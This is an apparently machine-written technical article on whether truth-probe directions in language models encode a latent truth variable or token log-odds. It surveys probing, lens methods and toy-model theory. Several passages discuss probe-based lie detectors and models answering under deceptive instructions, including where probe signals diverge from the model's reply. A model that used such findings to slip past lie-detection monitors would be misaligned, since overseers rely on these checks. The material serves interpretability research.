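# Whether truth directions in language models encode a latent truth variable or the log-odds of "True" and "Yes"

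## The two accounts and what each predicts

When a language model processes the sentence "The city of Chicago is in Canada," it computes thousands of numbers at every word. A simple classifier given only those numbers can usually identify the sentence as false. It measures how far the numbers lie along one fixed axis, which researchers call a truth direction. Some hope to use this direction to build lie detectors, but researchers disagree about what it encodes. On the latent account, it encodes a variable for truth that the model uses for several purposes, including choosing the word "True". On the token account, it encodes how much more likely the model is to output "True" (or "Yes") than "False" (or "No").

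A latent truth variable is easy to confuse with the log-odds of "True" because a good model outputs "True" mostly for true statements. Distinguishing them requires some technical concepts, which the Chicago sentence is enough to introduce.

### From a sentence to a score

The model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. If each word here is one token, the sentence has eight tokens, counting the full stop. Each token starts out as a vector and then passes through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention brings information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a small neural network then transforms the vector at each token separately (Herrmann and Levinstein, *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, 2024). Because information never moves from later tokens to earlier ones, the vector at "Chicago" cannot reflect "Canada", which comes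 later, but the vector at the full stop can reflect the whole sentence.

Each layer adds its output to a running sum, the residual stream. A hidden state, or activation, is the vector at one token position after one layer. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model used in several of the experiments, has 32 layers, so the eight tokens yield 256 hidden states of 4,096 numbers each.

To predict the next token, the model uses only the final hidden state at the last position. Every token in the vocabulary has its own output vector, the unembedding vector, and the dot product of that vector with the final hidden state is the token's logit. A function called the softmax turns the logits into probabilities. For two tokens, the difference of the logits is the log of the ratio of the probabilities:

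log [P("True") / P("False")] = logit("True") − logit("False")

This is the affirmation log-odds. At zero the two words are equally probable; at 2, "True" is about seven times as probable as "False".

A linear probe is a separate classifier that someone fits to the hidden states afterwards. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, follow a typical recipe. They collect the hidden states h of labelled statements at one layer, subtract the training mean μ, and fit a vector w so that

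p(true) = σ(w · (h − μ)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)),

matches the labels as well as possible. The vector w is the truth direction at that layer, and w · (h − μ) is the statement's score. Their simplest task has 1,594 sentences of the Chicago kind, 1,116 for fitting and 478 for testing. A good probe gives the Chicago sentence a negative score, and it does so without access to the text.

The usual metric for a probe is AUROC, the chance that a random true statement scores above a random false one. Guessing gives 0.5. A value near 0 means the probe separates true from false statements almost perfectly but scores the false ones higher.

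### Three places to read

"Log-odds" refers to a different prediction depending on the position from which the hidden state is taken, and much confusion comes from not specifying that position.

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, mostly take hidden states from the end of the statement. For LLaMA-2-13B, they use the hidden state after layer 15 at the full stop, and no text before the statement suggests that its truth is at issue. The next token would normally begin another sentence. Every token has a logit at every position, including "True", but the log-odds here compare two continuations that are both improbable in ordinary prose.

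When the words "This statement is:" follow the statement, the colon is the verdict position, and the log-odds there are the model's verdict. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) measures logit("True") − logit("False") at this kind of position, the last token of the prompt. Marks and Tegmark found that applying the model's output step directly to late hidden states at this position gives "true", "True" and "TRUE" as the top tokens, so it would be unsurprising if a probe there could predict the reply.

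In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) read activations later still, after adding the answer to the text. In their format the example becomes "Is the city of Chicago in Canada? Yes", with a twin that ends in "No", and the probe reads the last token of each. After "Yes", the log-odds of "Yes" measure how strongly the model predicts a second "Yes". The model's preference between the two answers has to be measured one step earlier, before either answer appears.

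*Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) formalizes the same distinction. Querying a model means ranking the answers a to a question q by p(a | q), before any answer appears, while probing means classifying the hidden state h([q, a]) after an answer has appeared. So when a probe and a query disagree, the two measurements were taken at different positions in the text as well as by different methods.

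### The token account has two forms

The immediate form ties the score to the log-odds at the position where the probe reads:

score ≈ a × [logit("True") − logit("False")] + b, with a > 0.

The log-odds account is easy to check, because a single run of the model provides both the activations and the log-odds. If the account is right, the truth direction at the last layer should be roughly parallel to the difference between the unembedding vectors of the two answer words, such as "True" and "False". The account is the natural first guess at the position where the model is about to give its verdict, but it seems less plausible at the full stop of a bare sentence, where nothing prompts the model to produce either word.

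The deferred form is more plausible at the full stop. In this form, the score predicts the log-odds that the model would produce if the text went on to ask for a verdict. Ordinary training could lead to this, because it adjusts a model to predict every later token and attention carries information forward. A model could therefore compute early on how strongly it favours "True" and store the result at the full stop for later use.

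The deferred form can fit almost any result, so researchers must first specify which question the model would be asked. "This statement is:" and "Is the following correct?" may produce different log-odds, and an instruction to answer falsely should reverse them. Even with the question fixed, the latent account implies the same correlation, because a stored truth value would also predict the later verdict. The deferred form is a distinct account only if it also claims that the model uses the stored quantity only for verdicts.

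### A latent account that can fail

Herrmann and Levinstein describe an internal representation of truth as a mechanism that tags a sentence as true or false, which the model then uses with other information to determine its output. This idea does not require the text to contain words like "true" or "false". In the toy model of *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025), a hidden variable T determines whether the facts in a short sequence are correct or random, and the sequences contain no word for "true".

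They propose four requirements for a representation to count as belief-like:

- **Accuracy:** the decoded values are right where the model ought to know.
- **Coherence:** a sentence and its negation get opposite values, and a paraphrase gets the same one.
- **Uniformity:** one decoding scheme works across subjects.
- **Use:** the representation helps to determine the output in the way a belief should.

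The first three criteria do little to separate the two accounts, because a competent model's log-odds for "True" would also be accurate, flip under negation, and work for both cities and sums. Evidence of use helps separate them only if the model uses the direction for something beyond its true-or-false verdict.

The latent account therefore makes three predictions. The variable is present even when nothing in the text calls for a verdict. It can differ from the reply, so a model told to call the Chicago sentence true still represents it as false somewhere in its activations. It also affects outputs other than the verdict.

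Herrmann and Levinstein offer a thought experiment for the last of these. A prompt describes someone leaving the house in the rain who can take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. An experimenter shifts the model's state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood along the truth direction. If the model's advice changes from the umbrella to the newspaper, a preference for the word "True" would not explain the change. They add that no comprehensive tests of this kind exist, because nobody knows the rest of the algorithm well enough to say what should change.

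The first commitment requires more than the ability to evaluate truth. Burns and colleagues point out that their method needs a model that actively evaluates the truth of its input, and a model able to do this might do it only on request. Poulis and colleagues compared probes on bare sentences with probes on the same sentences inside "Is the following correct? … Answer:". Both kinds worked on simple facts, but their directions were almost orthogonal. So a signal exists without the request, but along a different direction, which counts against the view that the direction is the same everywhere.

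### Why correlation cannot decide

Suppose probe scores at the full stop correlate at 0.9 with the log-odds at the verdict position. Both the deferred token account and the latent account predict this. If a truth variable T drives the verdict, with log-odds = βT + noise, then anything that measures T well will correlate with the log-odds, and the correlation will be stronger the more reliably the verdict reflects T.

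The two accounts are harder to tell apart in more accurate models, because truth and the model's verdict differ on fewer sentences. If a model gives the wrong verdict on 3 of 100 city sentences, only those three can distinguish the accounts. Statistically controlling for the log-odds does not solve this. The probe's score may still predict truth simply because it measures the model's lean toward "True" or "Yes" less noisily than the log-odds from a single prompt do.

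Tiwari and colleagues found limited overlap between the features aligned with a truth probe and those that affected the model's reply. They studied Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct under instructions to answer deceptively, using a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a hidden state as a sum of a few features from a learned set (16,384 here). They ranked the features by alignment with the probe, and separately by how sensitive the "True"/"False" margin was to each. The two top-200 lists shared 22 features. Removing 16 features common to both rankings flipped 13% of the replies. Removing 16 that only the probe weighted heavily flipped 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%.

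Much of what a probe detects may therefore have little effect on the reply, and only intervention can show which part affects it. This does not yet support the latent account, because these experiments measured the "True"/"False" margin itself, and the features that only the probe weighted could encode anything correlated with truth.

### Readings that belong to neither account

Plausibility is the most obvious of these. "The city of Chicago is in Canada" is both false and unlikely as text. Negation helps separate plausibility from truth. Marks and Tegmark note that after "The city of Paris is not in", LLaMA-2-70B gives "France" the highest probability of any country, so the most likely sentence is false. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, added typos, translated statements and scrambled their word order, and found that true and false statements separated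 less well as the text became less like training data. This shows that familiar wording affects what the probe reads, but not that the direction measures plausibility, since a model may simply fail to parse a garbled sentence.

A cruder version of the worry is that the wording alone reveals the answer. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) tests this with a classifier that uses only short runs of words and has no access to the model. Trained on affirmative and negated city sentences and tested on negated Spanish translations, it scored 0.50, which is chance. The published probes scored 0.96 and 0.99 on the same transfer. Surface wording therefore doesn't explain the probes' success on this transfer. They could still be tracking the model's estimate of how plausible a statement is, because a classifier with no knowledge of the world can't test for that.

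Another possibility is that the direction encodes the answer the task asks for. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) trains its probes to predict the instructed output, so under an instruction to lie, the target for the Chicago sentence is "True". Under an instruction to be honest, the required answer and the truth have the same label on every example. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, shows that a probe fitted only on such examples could be reading either, and distinguishes them with trials that require a false answer, given as a randomly assigned letter.

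Common belief is harder to exclude. Marks and Tegmark concede that they cannot use their statements to distinguish "true" from "commonly believed" or "verifiable". Herrmann and Levinstein explain that researchers need sentences whose truth nobody disputes to grade a probe, and on those sentences truth and common belief coincide. A variable for common belief would also be latent and not tied to any verdict token, so evidence against the token account is not automatically evidence that the direction encodes truth.

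### Five tests

In the test that erases the token direction, the experimenter removes from each hidden state its component along the difference between the unembedding vectors of "True" and "False", then fits the probe again. In the test of other outputs, the experimenter shifts the state of the Chicago sentence towards "true" and continues the text with a phrase like "Visitors to Chicago pay in". On the latent account, Canadian dollars should become more probable. Marks and Tegmark measured P("TRUE") − P("FALSE") in their interventions, which should move under both the deferred form and the latent account. The predictions of those two conflict most sharply in the last row.

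| Test | Token account, immediate form | Token account, deferred form | Latent account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the verdict context | True and false separate only as far as the log-odds at the full stop do | Separation remains, and the score predicts the later verdict | Separation remains |
| Change the reply symbols | The score follows "True" against "False", even when neither is a possible reply | Little change, since the model could still give a "True" verdict | Little change |
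| Compare errors | The score errs where the log-odds at that position err | The score errs with the later verdict, instructed lies included | The score shares errors of ignorance but stays correct through instructed lies |
| Erase the token direction | The refitted probe falls towards chance | The probe may survive at the full stop | The probe survives |
| Intervene and look at other outputs | Only the probabilities of the verdict words move | Only verdicts move | Answers that depend on the statement move too |

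## How the softmax turns token log-odds into a direction

At the last layer, the model's output weights already contain a direction for the log-odds of "True", so researchers can derive it without a search. The derivation is short, but it is hard to extend to the middle layers, where researchers usually look for truth directions.

### The identity at the last layer

Write f(x) for the final hidden state after a text x, and g(y) for the unembedding vector of a token y, so that the logit of y is f(x) · g(y). The softmax divides exp(f(x) · g(y)) by the same sum for every token, and that sum cancels in the ratio of two probabilities:

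ln [P(True | x) / P(False | x)] = f(x) · (g(True) − g(False)).

Once training ends, the difference u = g(True) − g(False) is the same for every text. The log-odds are therefore exactly linear in the final hidden state, and a probe with w = u would reproduce them without fitting.

*Overthinking the Truth* (Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt, 2023) gives the full output step, which includes a normalisation that rescales the hidden state just before the unembedding. Here f(x) means the normalised state, for which the identity is exact.

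In a model with two-dimensional states, if f = (2, 1) and u = (1, −1), the log-odds are u · f = 2 − 1 = 1, so "True" is about 2.7 times as probable as "False". Adding u to f gives (3, 0) and raises the log-odds to 3, which makes "True" about 20 times as probable as "False". Adding (1, 1) to f instead gives (3, 2) and leaves the log-odds at 1, because (1, 1) is perpendicular to u.

Now suppose that every true statement has the final hidden state (3, 2) and every false one has (1, 0). The log-odds of "True" are 1 in both cases, so they don't distinguish true statements from false ones. But a linear probe along the direction (1, 1) separates them perfectly, scoring the true statements 5 and the false ones 1.

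In a real model, a direction like (1, 1) would still affect some tokens' logits, since the final hidden state is used only to produce logits. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026) assume in *Concept Component Analysis* that the differences between unembedding vectors span the whole space, and argue that random initialisation makes exceptions extremely unlikely. If so, every direction w is a weighted sum of these differences, and every probe score at the last layer is a weighted sum of token log-odds, plus a constant. The two accounts can then disagree at that layer only about which tokens' log-odds make up the score.

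An intervention that adds u can raise the log-odds of "True" against "False" and still make "True" less probable. Let g(True) = (1, 0) and g(False) = (0, 1), and suppose a third token, "Paris", has vector (2, −1). At f = (2, 1), the probability of "True" is 24%. Adding u = (1, −1) to f raises the log-odds of "True" against "False" from 1 to 3, but it also raises the logit of "Paris" from 3 to 6, so the probability of "True" drops to 5%.

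In *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, Park, Nief and colleagues (2026) trace such side effects to adding a probe vector to a hidden state. The vector measures a state, but adding it won't necessarily change the state in the intended way. They steered Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, from plain verbs to third-person ones after the words "to build and" in a sentence about what taxpayers pay for. Adding the probe vector directly moved much of the probability to the unrelated word "to". Their alternative adds the probe vector to the model's average predicted unembedding vector, then finds the hidden state that yields the new average. They prove that this method reaches a given probe score with the smallest possible change in the output distribution, measured by its divergence from the original.

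So even on the token account, adding a truth direction to a hidden state will change the probabilities of words other than the verdict words. Evidence for a latent truth variable has to come from those probabilities changing in the right way, as the probability of "Canadian dollars" should in the Chicago test.

### When the next token reveals the concept

The identity gives a direction for every pair of tokens, including unrelated pairs, but it does not explain why "True"/"False" and "Yes"/"No" should share one. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) offers an explanation based on a simple model of text.

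In their model, binary concepts C₁, …, Cₘ underlie every text, and a context fixes only some of them. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" fixes royalty but not gender, which the next token, "king" or "queen", settles. The language model has to learn the probability of each full set of concept values c given the context's partial set d. It estimates this probability with a softmax over f(d) · g(c).

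Their Theorem 3 starts from a condition on log-odds. Pick a concept Cᵢ. For every setting of the other concepts, and every context d that leaves Cᵢ open, suppose the model has learned

ln [P(c with Cᵢ = 0 | d) / P(c with Cᵢ = 1 | d)] = ln [P(Cᵢ = 0) / P(Cᵢ = 1)].

The right-hand side is a constant, so the unembedding differences for Cᵢ, such as "queen" minus "king" and "woman" minus "man", are all parallel once we ignore any component orthogonal to f(d) for every context d that leaves Cᵢ open. If Δ and Δ′ are two of these differences, the identity and the condition give f(d) · Δ = f(d) · Δ′ for every such d. Then f(d) · (Δ − Δ′) = 0, so Δ and Δ′ differ only in the component we ignored.

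The condition holds when concepts are independent of one another, which they rarely are in language, and Jiang and colleagues call it restrictive. Theorem 4 instead concerns the effect of training. If the context has already established that the ruler is a woman, "king" should have a probability near zero. A softmax can produce that probability only if f(d) · Δ is very large, and the same is true for every other pair of tokens that differs in gender. The Δ of each pair must therefore solve the same classification problem, separating the contexts that fix Cᵢ = 1 from those that fix Cᵢ = 0. With the context vectors held fixed and a simplified exponential loss, gradient descent (training by small steps that reduce the loss) turns every Δ towards the direction that separates the two sets of contexts with the widest margin, so the cosine between any two of these differences tends to 1.

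Both theorems concern output vectors, but a truth direction is a difference between hidden states, so the token account depends on the paper's Theorem 5, in which the context vectors are also trained. If the vectors start out equal in length and at right angles, training also aligns the hidden-state difference f(Cᵢ = 1) − f(Cᵢ = 0) with the unembedding differences.

Simulations with three to seven concepts agreed, with average cosines of 0.97 to 0.99 between the two kinds of difference. Jiang and colleagues also compared LLaMA-2-7B's hidden states for the same sentences in French and Spanish. The average difference between these states aligned better with matching token pairs than with unrelated ones, but the cosines were well below those in the simulations. Language is a favourable case, because almost any next word shows which language a text is in.

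### A variable that no next token reveals

Jiang and colleagues' theory assumes that the value of every concept can be determined from the next token, which is a poor fit for the concept of truth. They made the assumption for simplicity and acknowledge that it may fail in real language models.

The assumption is reasonable at a verdict position. Let T be 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one. If the model writes "True" when T = 1 and "False" when T = 0, then P(True | x) = P(T = 1 | x), and the log-odds of the words equal the log-odds of T. The two accounts then describe the same number, so no measurement at the last layer of that position could distinguish them.

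At the full stop of "The city of Chicago is in Canada." the next token might be "It", "The" or a line break, none of which reveals T. In the extreme case where T makes no difference to the next token, a perfectly trained model would assign the same probabilities after a true statement as after an otherwise equivalent false one. The log-odds for every pair of tokens would then also be the same, so if the unembedding differences span the space, the two final states must be identical. In this case the softmax argument implies that the last layer should have no truth direction, although the argument seemed to be a reason to expect one.

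In real text, a correction or another error may be slightly more likely after a false statement, so T shifts some probabilities a little. A model may also encode T in earlier layers to help predict later tokens, as the toy model in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* does.

Liu, Gao and colleagues drop the assumption that tokens reveal concepts and let each concept merely change the probabilities of tokens. Their main equation, applied to "True" and "False" and with a remainder left out, becomes

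ln [P(True | x) / P(False | x)] ≈ δ · ln [P(T = 1 | x) / P(T = 0 | x)] + terms for other concepts + constant,

where δ = P(T = 1 | next token is "True") − P(T = 1 | next token is "False"). If T = 1 in 95% of the places where "True" comes next and in 15% of those where "False" does, δ is 0.8. The other concepts enter in the same way. If "True" turns up more often than "False" in computer code, for instance, then being in code contributes to the log-odds too. The direction u would be a blend with truth as one ingredient, and erasing u would leave some of the truth signal behind.

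This is a useful picture of how a latent variable and a token preference could share one vector space, but the proof does not really cover verdict words such as "True" and "False". It requires that the context leave almost no uncertainty about any concept, and that the concept probabilities hardly change from one next token to another. If "True" and "False" provide any information about truth, they violate the second requirement. A lemma in the same proof also shows that the weighted sum of concept terms, which is the informative part of the equation, shrinks to zero in the limit.

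### Carrying the direction back to earlier layers

*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) points out that theorems of this kind apply only to the vector that enters the softmax. Experiments, however, tend to find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers of a network. In one 28-layer model, probing and steering for truthfulness and several other traits worked best at layer 15. The survey lists why this happens as an open problem. The softmax makes token log-odds linear in the final state, but this does not establish whether or why hidden states in the middle layers, at the end of a plain statement, should separate by truth.

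The token account can still be extended to those layers. Let h be the hidden state at some middle layer at the full stop, and let F(h) be the final state that the remaining layers compute from it, with the rest of the text held fixed. The log-odds are F(h) · u. F is not linear, but for a small change ε,

F(h + ε) ≈ F(h) + Jε,

where J is the Jacobian, the matrix of partial derivatives of F at h. The log-odds therefore change by about (Jε) · u, which equals ε · (Jᵀu). Of all small changes of a given length, the one along Jᵀu raises the log-odds most. This is the strongest version of the token account at a middle layer, because it takes into account everything the later layers do to the state.

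The formula covers both forms of the account. Jᵀu is the direction for the immediate form if F(h) is the final state at the same full stop, and for the deferred form if F(h) is the final state at the colon of an added "This statement is:". In both cases, anyone with access to the model's weights can compute it.

Jᵀu also varies with the input. If J has the rows (1, 1) and (0, 1) for one sentence and (1, 1) and (1, 0) for another, then with u = (1, −1) as before, Jᵀu is (1, 0) for the first sentence and (0, 1) for the second. The two sentences share a direction at the last layer but have perpendicular directions at the earlier one. In real transformers, Jᵀu varies because the text determines how much attention goes to each token, which neurons are active and how strongly the normalisation rescales the state. If a prompt asks for the wrong answer and the later layers produce it by turning a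 "true" state into the reply "False", the sign of Jᵀu should flip.

A probe uses the same w for every statement. The token account can therefore explain a successful probe in the middle of the network only if Jᵀu barely changes across the statements tested, or if some average of it is good enough.

### Fixed substitutes for the Jacobian

Several tools replace the input-dependent J with one matrix per layer. They are meant to show which words a hidden state makes more likely, but if we ignore the normalisation, each also gives a direction for "True" against "False".

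| Tool | Direction at a middle layer | Source of the matrix |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | u | None: the final output step applies directly to the middle layer |
| Tuned lens | Aᵀu | A is part of a map trained to match the model's final prediction |
| Jacobian lens | J̄ᵀu | J̄ is the average Jacobian over many prompts and positions |

The logit lens is reliable only where a layer stores concepts along the directions they will have at the output. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) notes that only the last few layers have to do this. Some earlier components do too. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) searched several models for directions with words like "true" and "false" at their poles, and counted 6,310 in a Qwen model. It lists a neuron in layer 18 that promotes "true" and "yes" and suppresses "false". The search selected for such directions, so the count does not show how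 much of a truth probe they account for.

Even where the logit lens works, the answer it decodes from a middle layer can differ from the model's final answer. Halawi and colleagues gave GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model from 2021, classification examples with systematically swapped labels. The full model imitated the errors and classified 37% of new cases correctly on average. When they removed every layer after the sixteenth and decoded from there, accuracy rose to 48%. If a mid-layer probe is right where the model's answer is wrong, it may still be reading log-odds that favor a token and that later layers reversed. This possibility weakens one argument for the view that truth directions encode a latent truth variable.

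The tuned lens corrects for changes between layers by fitting a linear map and an offset to the model's final predictions. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew et al., 2026) compared it with the other two on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the first third of the network, the linear map was close to the identity, and nearly all of the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens came from the offset, which is the same for every input. In later layers, the tuned lens tended to show the eventual output and miss the intermediate steps.

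Their own tool, the Jacobian lens, averages J over a thousand prompts and over the current and all later positions, because a Jacobian from a single prompt mixes a general tendency to produce a word with that prompt's particular use of the concept. The lens therefore suits the deferred form, although it averages over ordinary text rather than requests for a verdict. Through most of the network, it predicted the next token less accurately than the other two lenses, but removing its directions on multi-step questions changed the output about twice as much as removing theirs. A direction that predicts the log-odds of "True" well may therefore contribute little to producing them.

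### What the angle between two directions can show

One could test the token account by fitting a truth probe w and measuring the angle between w and Jᵀu, but both a small angle and a large one are harder to interpret than they seem.

Even if the angle is large, the probe may still succeed because of the log-odds. Suppose true statements lie at (2, 1) and false ones at (0, 1), with u = (1, −1) as before. The log-odds are 1 and −1, so u separates the two groups perfectly, but so do (1, 0) and (1, 1). Larger models can have more such directions. As *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) notes, many directions fit a training set that has fewer examples than the hidden state has dimensions. With 1,116 training sentences and 4,096 dimensions, a subspace of at least 2,980 dimensions is perpendicular to every training state, and adding any vector in it to w leaves every training score unchanged.

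The choice of examples also matters. Jayabahu fitted two truth probes at the same layers of Gemma-9B, one only on trials that required the true answer and the other on a mixture of trials. The cosine similarity between their directions was above 0.95 in the sampled shallow layers and between 0.40 and 0.55 in the deep ones. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) reports that in the Italian model Minerva-7B, removing directions found with a Jacobian lens had different effects from removing those found with a linear probe.

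A probe can also lie mostly outside the token directions and still depend on them for its effect. Gurnee and colleagues fitted probes for concepts that a model has to infer to answer a question, such as the country that a description refers to. Combinations of 25 Jacobian-lens vectors accounted for 10–15% of a probe's squared length, which corresponds to a cosine below 0.4. Swapping that part for the equivalent part of another concept's probe changed the answer to match the other concept in 61% of trials. Swapping the much larger remainder did so in 28%, and in only 6% when the experimenters stopped the change from reaching the lens directions.

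A small angle would not refute the latent account either. The lens vector for "spider" comes entirely from the model's tendency to produce the word "spider". Gurnee and colleagues gave the model the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" and swapped the "spider" component of its hidden states for the "ant" component. The top answer changed from 8 to 6, although neither animal's name appears in the prompt or the answer. In another test, they replaced the vector for one country, month, animal or number with the vector for another, across 16 kinds of question, such as a country's capital or its language. The answer that fitted the new concept ranked first in 76 of 192 trials. A direction computed from the odds of "True" could likewise serve as the model's general-purpose record of truth.

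## How a truth variable can form without the words "True" or "Yes"

Tracking truth could help a model predict text even if the text never labels statements as true or false. If false statements tend to appear together, detecting one helps the model predict the words of the next. Shauli Ravfogel and colleagues call this the truth co-occurrence hypothesis in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*. They trained small transformers on artificial text that has this property but no word for "true", "false", "yes" or "no", and a truth direction still appeared.

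### Why tracking truth lowers the loss

Each training example has four tokens, x y x′ y′, where x and x′ are subjects and y and y′ are their attributes. Every subject x has one correct attribute, g(x). For each example, the generator first draws a hidden bit T, which is 1 with probability ρ. If T = 1, both attributes are correct, as in "Chicago, United States, Toronto, Canada". If T = 0, the generator picks both at random from the set A of all attributes, which might give "Chicago, Peru, Toronto, Japan".

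T never appears in the text, but the first pair nearly always reveals it, because a random attribute is correct with probability only 1/|A|. A model that has memorised the correct attributes can therefore infer T before it predicts y′.

The benefit is easy to calculate when |A| is very large. The loss on a token is −log₂ of the probability that the model gave it. A model that ignores T does best by giving g(x′) probability ρ and spreading the other 1 − ρ evenly over the remaining attributes. Its loss on y′ is then −log₂ ρ in a true sequence and log₂|A| − log₂(1 − ρ) in a false one. A model that knows T loses nothing in a true sequence and log₂|A| in a false one, where it can only guess. The average saving is

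H₂(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ),

the binary entropy of ρ. This is largest at ρ = 0.5, where knowing T saves 1 bit per example. At ρ = 0.99, the value in most of the experiments, it saves about 0.08 bits. Most of that comes from the false sequences: knowing T saves 6.6 bits on each of them, but they make up only one example in a hundred.

The theorems of Jiang and colleagues don't cover this case, because they assume that the next token reveals the concept. Here no fixed pair of tokens distinguishes T = 1 from T = 0. For example, "Canada" is evidence of a true sequence after "Toronto" and of a false one after "Chicago".

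### How subtraction and normalisation expose a false pair

To find out how a model could compute T, Ravfogel and colleagues reduced the transformer to a single attention layer followed by normalisation. Attention is fixed and equally weighted, so each position receives the average over the tokens up to and including itself. Training changes only the value matrix W, which transforms each token's vector before attention averages it with the others. Every token z has an input vector e_z and a separate unembedding vector u_z. All of these vectors have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another.

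After training, W has a simple structure:

W e_x = −α₁ e_x + β₁ u_g(x)

W e_y = α₂ e_g⁻¹(y) − β₂ u_y

Here g⁻¹(y) is the subject that attribute y belongs to, and all four coefficients are positive. A subject thus contributes a prediction of its correct attribute and subtracts its own input vector. An attribute does the reverse: it contributes the input vector of its proper subject and subtracts its own unembedding vector. For a pair, the contributions add up to

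ζ(x, y) = −α₁ e_x + α₂ e_g⁻¹(y) + β₁ u_g(x) − β₂ u_y.

Suppose all four coefficients are 1 and each country has only one city. For "Chicago, United States", the two Chicago terms cancel and so do the two United States terms, which leaves a vector of squared length 0. For "Chicago, Canada", nothing cancels, so the sum contains −Chicago, +Toronto, +United States and −Canada. These are four perpendicular vectors of length 1, so the sum's squared length is 4. With other coefficients, a false pair's squared length exceeds a true pair's by 2α₁α₂ + 2β₁β₂.

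A linear probe can't detect this difference before normalisation, because the hidden state at y is the sum of a part that depends only on x and a part that depends only on y. The states for "Chicago, United States" and "Toronto, Canada" therefore add up to the same vector as the states for "Chicago, Canada" and "Toronto, United States". Any linear score has the same total over the two true pairs as over the two false ones, so no threshold can have both true pairs above it and both false pairs below.

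Normalisation changes this by dividing each state by its length. The state at y also contains the input vector of y and a vector p₂, of length 1, that marks the second position. Attention averages over two tokens, which halves ζ and reduces its squared length in the false case from 4 to 1. If the small contributions from the position vectors cancel, the state has squared length 2 for a true pair and 3 for a false one. After normalisation, its component along p₂ is 1/√2 ≈ 0.71 for a true pair and 1/√3 ≈ 0.58 for a false one. A threshold of 0.64 on this component separates the two classes, so p₂ has become a truth direction.

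Theorem 2 of the paper states that, in general, a linear separator exists at y only with normalisation, and that normalisation is sufficient whenever 2α₁α₂ + 2β₁β₂ is not zero. The proof doesn't account for attention halving ζ, so the theorem's formula gives a margin of 0.15 in this example, when the true margin is 0.065.

Theorem 1 concerns the prediction of y′. After a true first pair, the correct attribute g(x′) has the highest logit. After a false one, its logit ties with that of g(x). In "Chicago, United States, Toronto", the token "United States" cancels the prediction that "Chicago" produced, so "Canada" has the highest logit. In "Chicago, Peru, Toronto", the prediction of "United States" remains, and its logit equals that of "Canada". The state vector is also longer after a false pair, so normalisation shrinks all the logits and flattens the distribution.

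A linear probe can read truth perfectly along p₂, even though p₂ is perpendicular to every unembedding vector. Adding p₂ to the normalised state would not change the probability of any token, so p₂ does not encode the log-odds of any pair of words. The model's confidence depends on the length of the state before normalisation, and p₂ happens to make that length linearly readable. A direction perpendicular to every unembedding vector exists only because the toy model has about twice as many dimensions as tokens. In a real model, the unembedding differences probably span the whole space.

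### Memorisation first, truth later

Ravfogel and colleagues then trained models whose embeddings and attention pattern could also change. The standard version had one layer, 512 subjects, 512 attributes and ρ = 0.99. Within about 1,000 batches, it had memorised the correct attributes and predicted them with near certainty, even after a false first pair. Truth became linearly readable at x′ quite suddenly, after about 7,500 batches. By then the model had seen roughly a million examples, about 10,000 of them false.

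At about the same time, the model began to give the correct attribute a lower probability after a false pair, as expected if it uses T. As in the toy model, the separation appeared only after the normalisation step. The learned embeddings cancelled in a similar way, because a subject's vector was roughly the negative of its correct attribute's vector along the embeddings' main axis of variation.

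The position of the signal fits the loss argument. Probes reached an AUROC of 0.91 at x′, where the model predicts y′, but only 0.57 at y. The token after y is a random subject whether T is 1 or 0, so the model has no immediate use for T there. Models with more layers sometimes computed T at y anyway. In four of five runs with three layers, the model first encoded truth at y and then copied it to x′. This resembles the deferred token account, in which a model stores a verdict for later use, except that these models have no verdict to store.

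When every training sequence is true (ρ = 1), the simplified model still learns a truth direction, but the trained models did not. In the simplified model, a few gradient steps on true sequences are enough to produce the structure of W (Theorem 3). In the trained models, attention soon concentrated on x′ and left out the first pair, which doesn't help predict y′ when every sequence is true. The direction did form at ρ = 0.999, though later than at 0.99, so a model that can learn where to attend apparently needs some false sequences in training, but one in a thousand is enough.

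Small transformers trained on English sentences also memorised first and encoded truth later. The team took simple statements from CounterFact, a dataset of facts such as which language a person speaks, and made false versions by swapping in another attribute of the same kind. They then trained the models, which had the usual feed-forward layers, on pairs of statements that were either both true or both false. By the end of training, the models' last layer separated true from false almost perfectly. But each model saw only one kind of fact, so the experiment could not show whether different kinds would share a direction. The researchers had also built the clustering of falsehoods into the data by pairing the statements this way.

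### Do falsehoods cluster in real text?

As evidence that false statements tend to appear together, Ravfogel and colleagues used MAVEN-FACT, a collection of news articles in which annotators labelled the factuality of each event mentioned. Of the 71,274 mentions labelled "certain", 2.1% were certainly false. If these were scattered at random, two mentions from the same article would both be false with probability 0.00044. The observed rate was 0.0009, about twice as high.

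This support is weaker than it looks because labels of this type record whether the text presents an event as having happened. If an article correctly reports that the police did not arrest anyone, the arrest is labeled certainly false, although the article contains no false claim. The figures show that denied or negated events cluster, but false statements may not cluster the same way.

The behaviour of pretrained models is more direct evidence. When Llama-3-8B completed a sentence about the language someone speaks, it gave the correct final word a probability 4.55 times lower after two false sentences of the same kind than after two true ones. So the model adjusts its predictions to the truth of the preceding sentences, or at least to a pattern of wrong answers.

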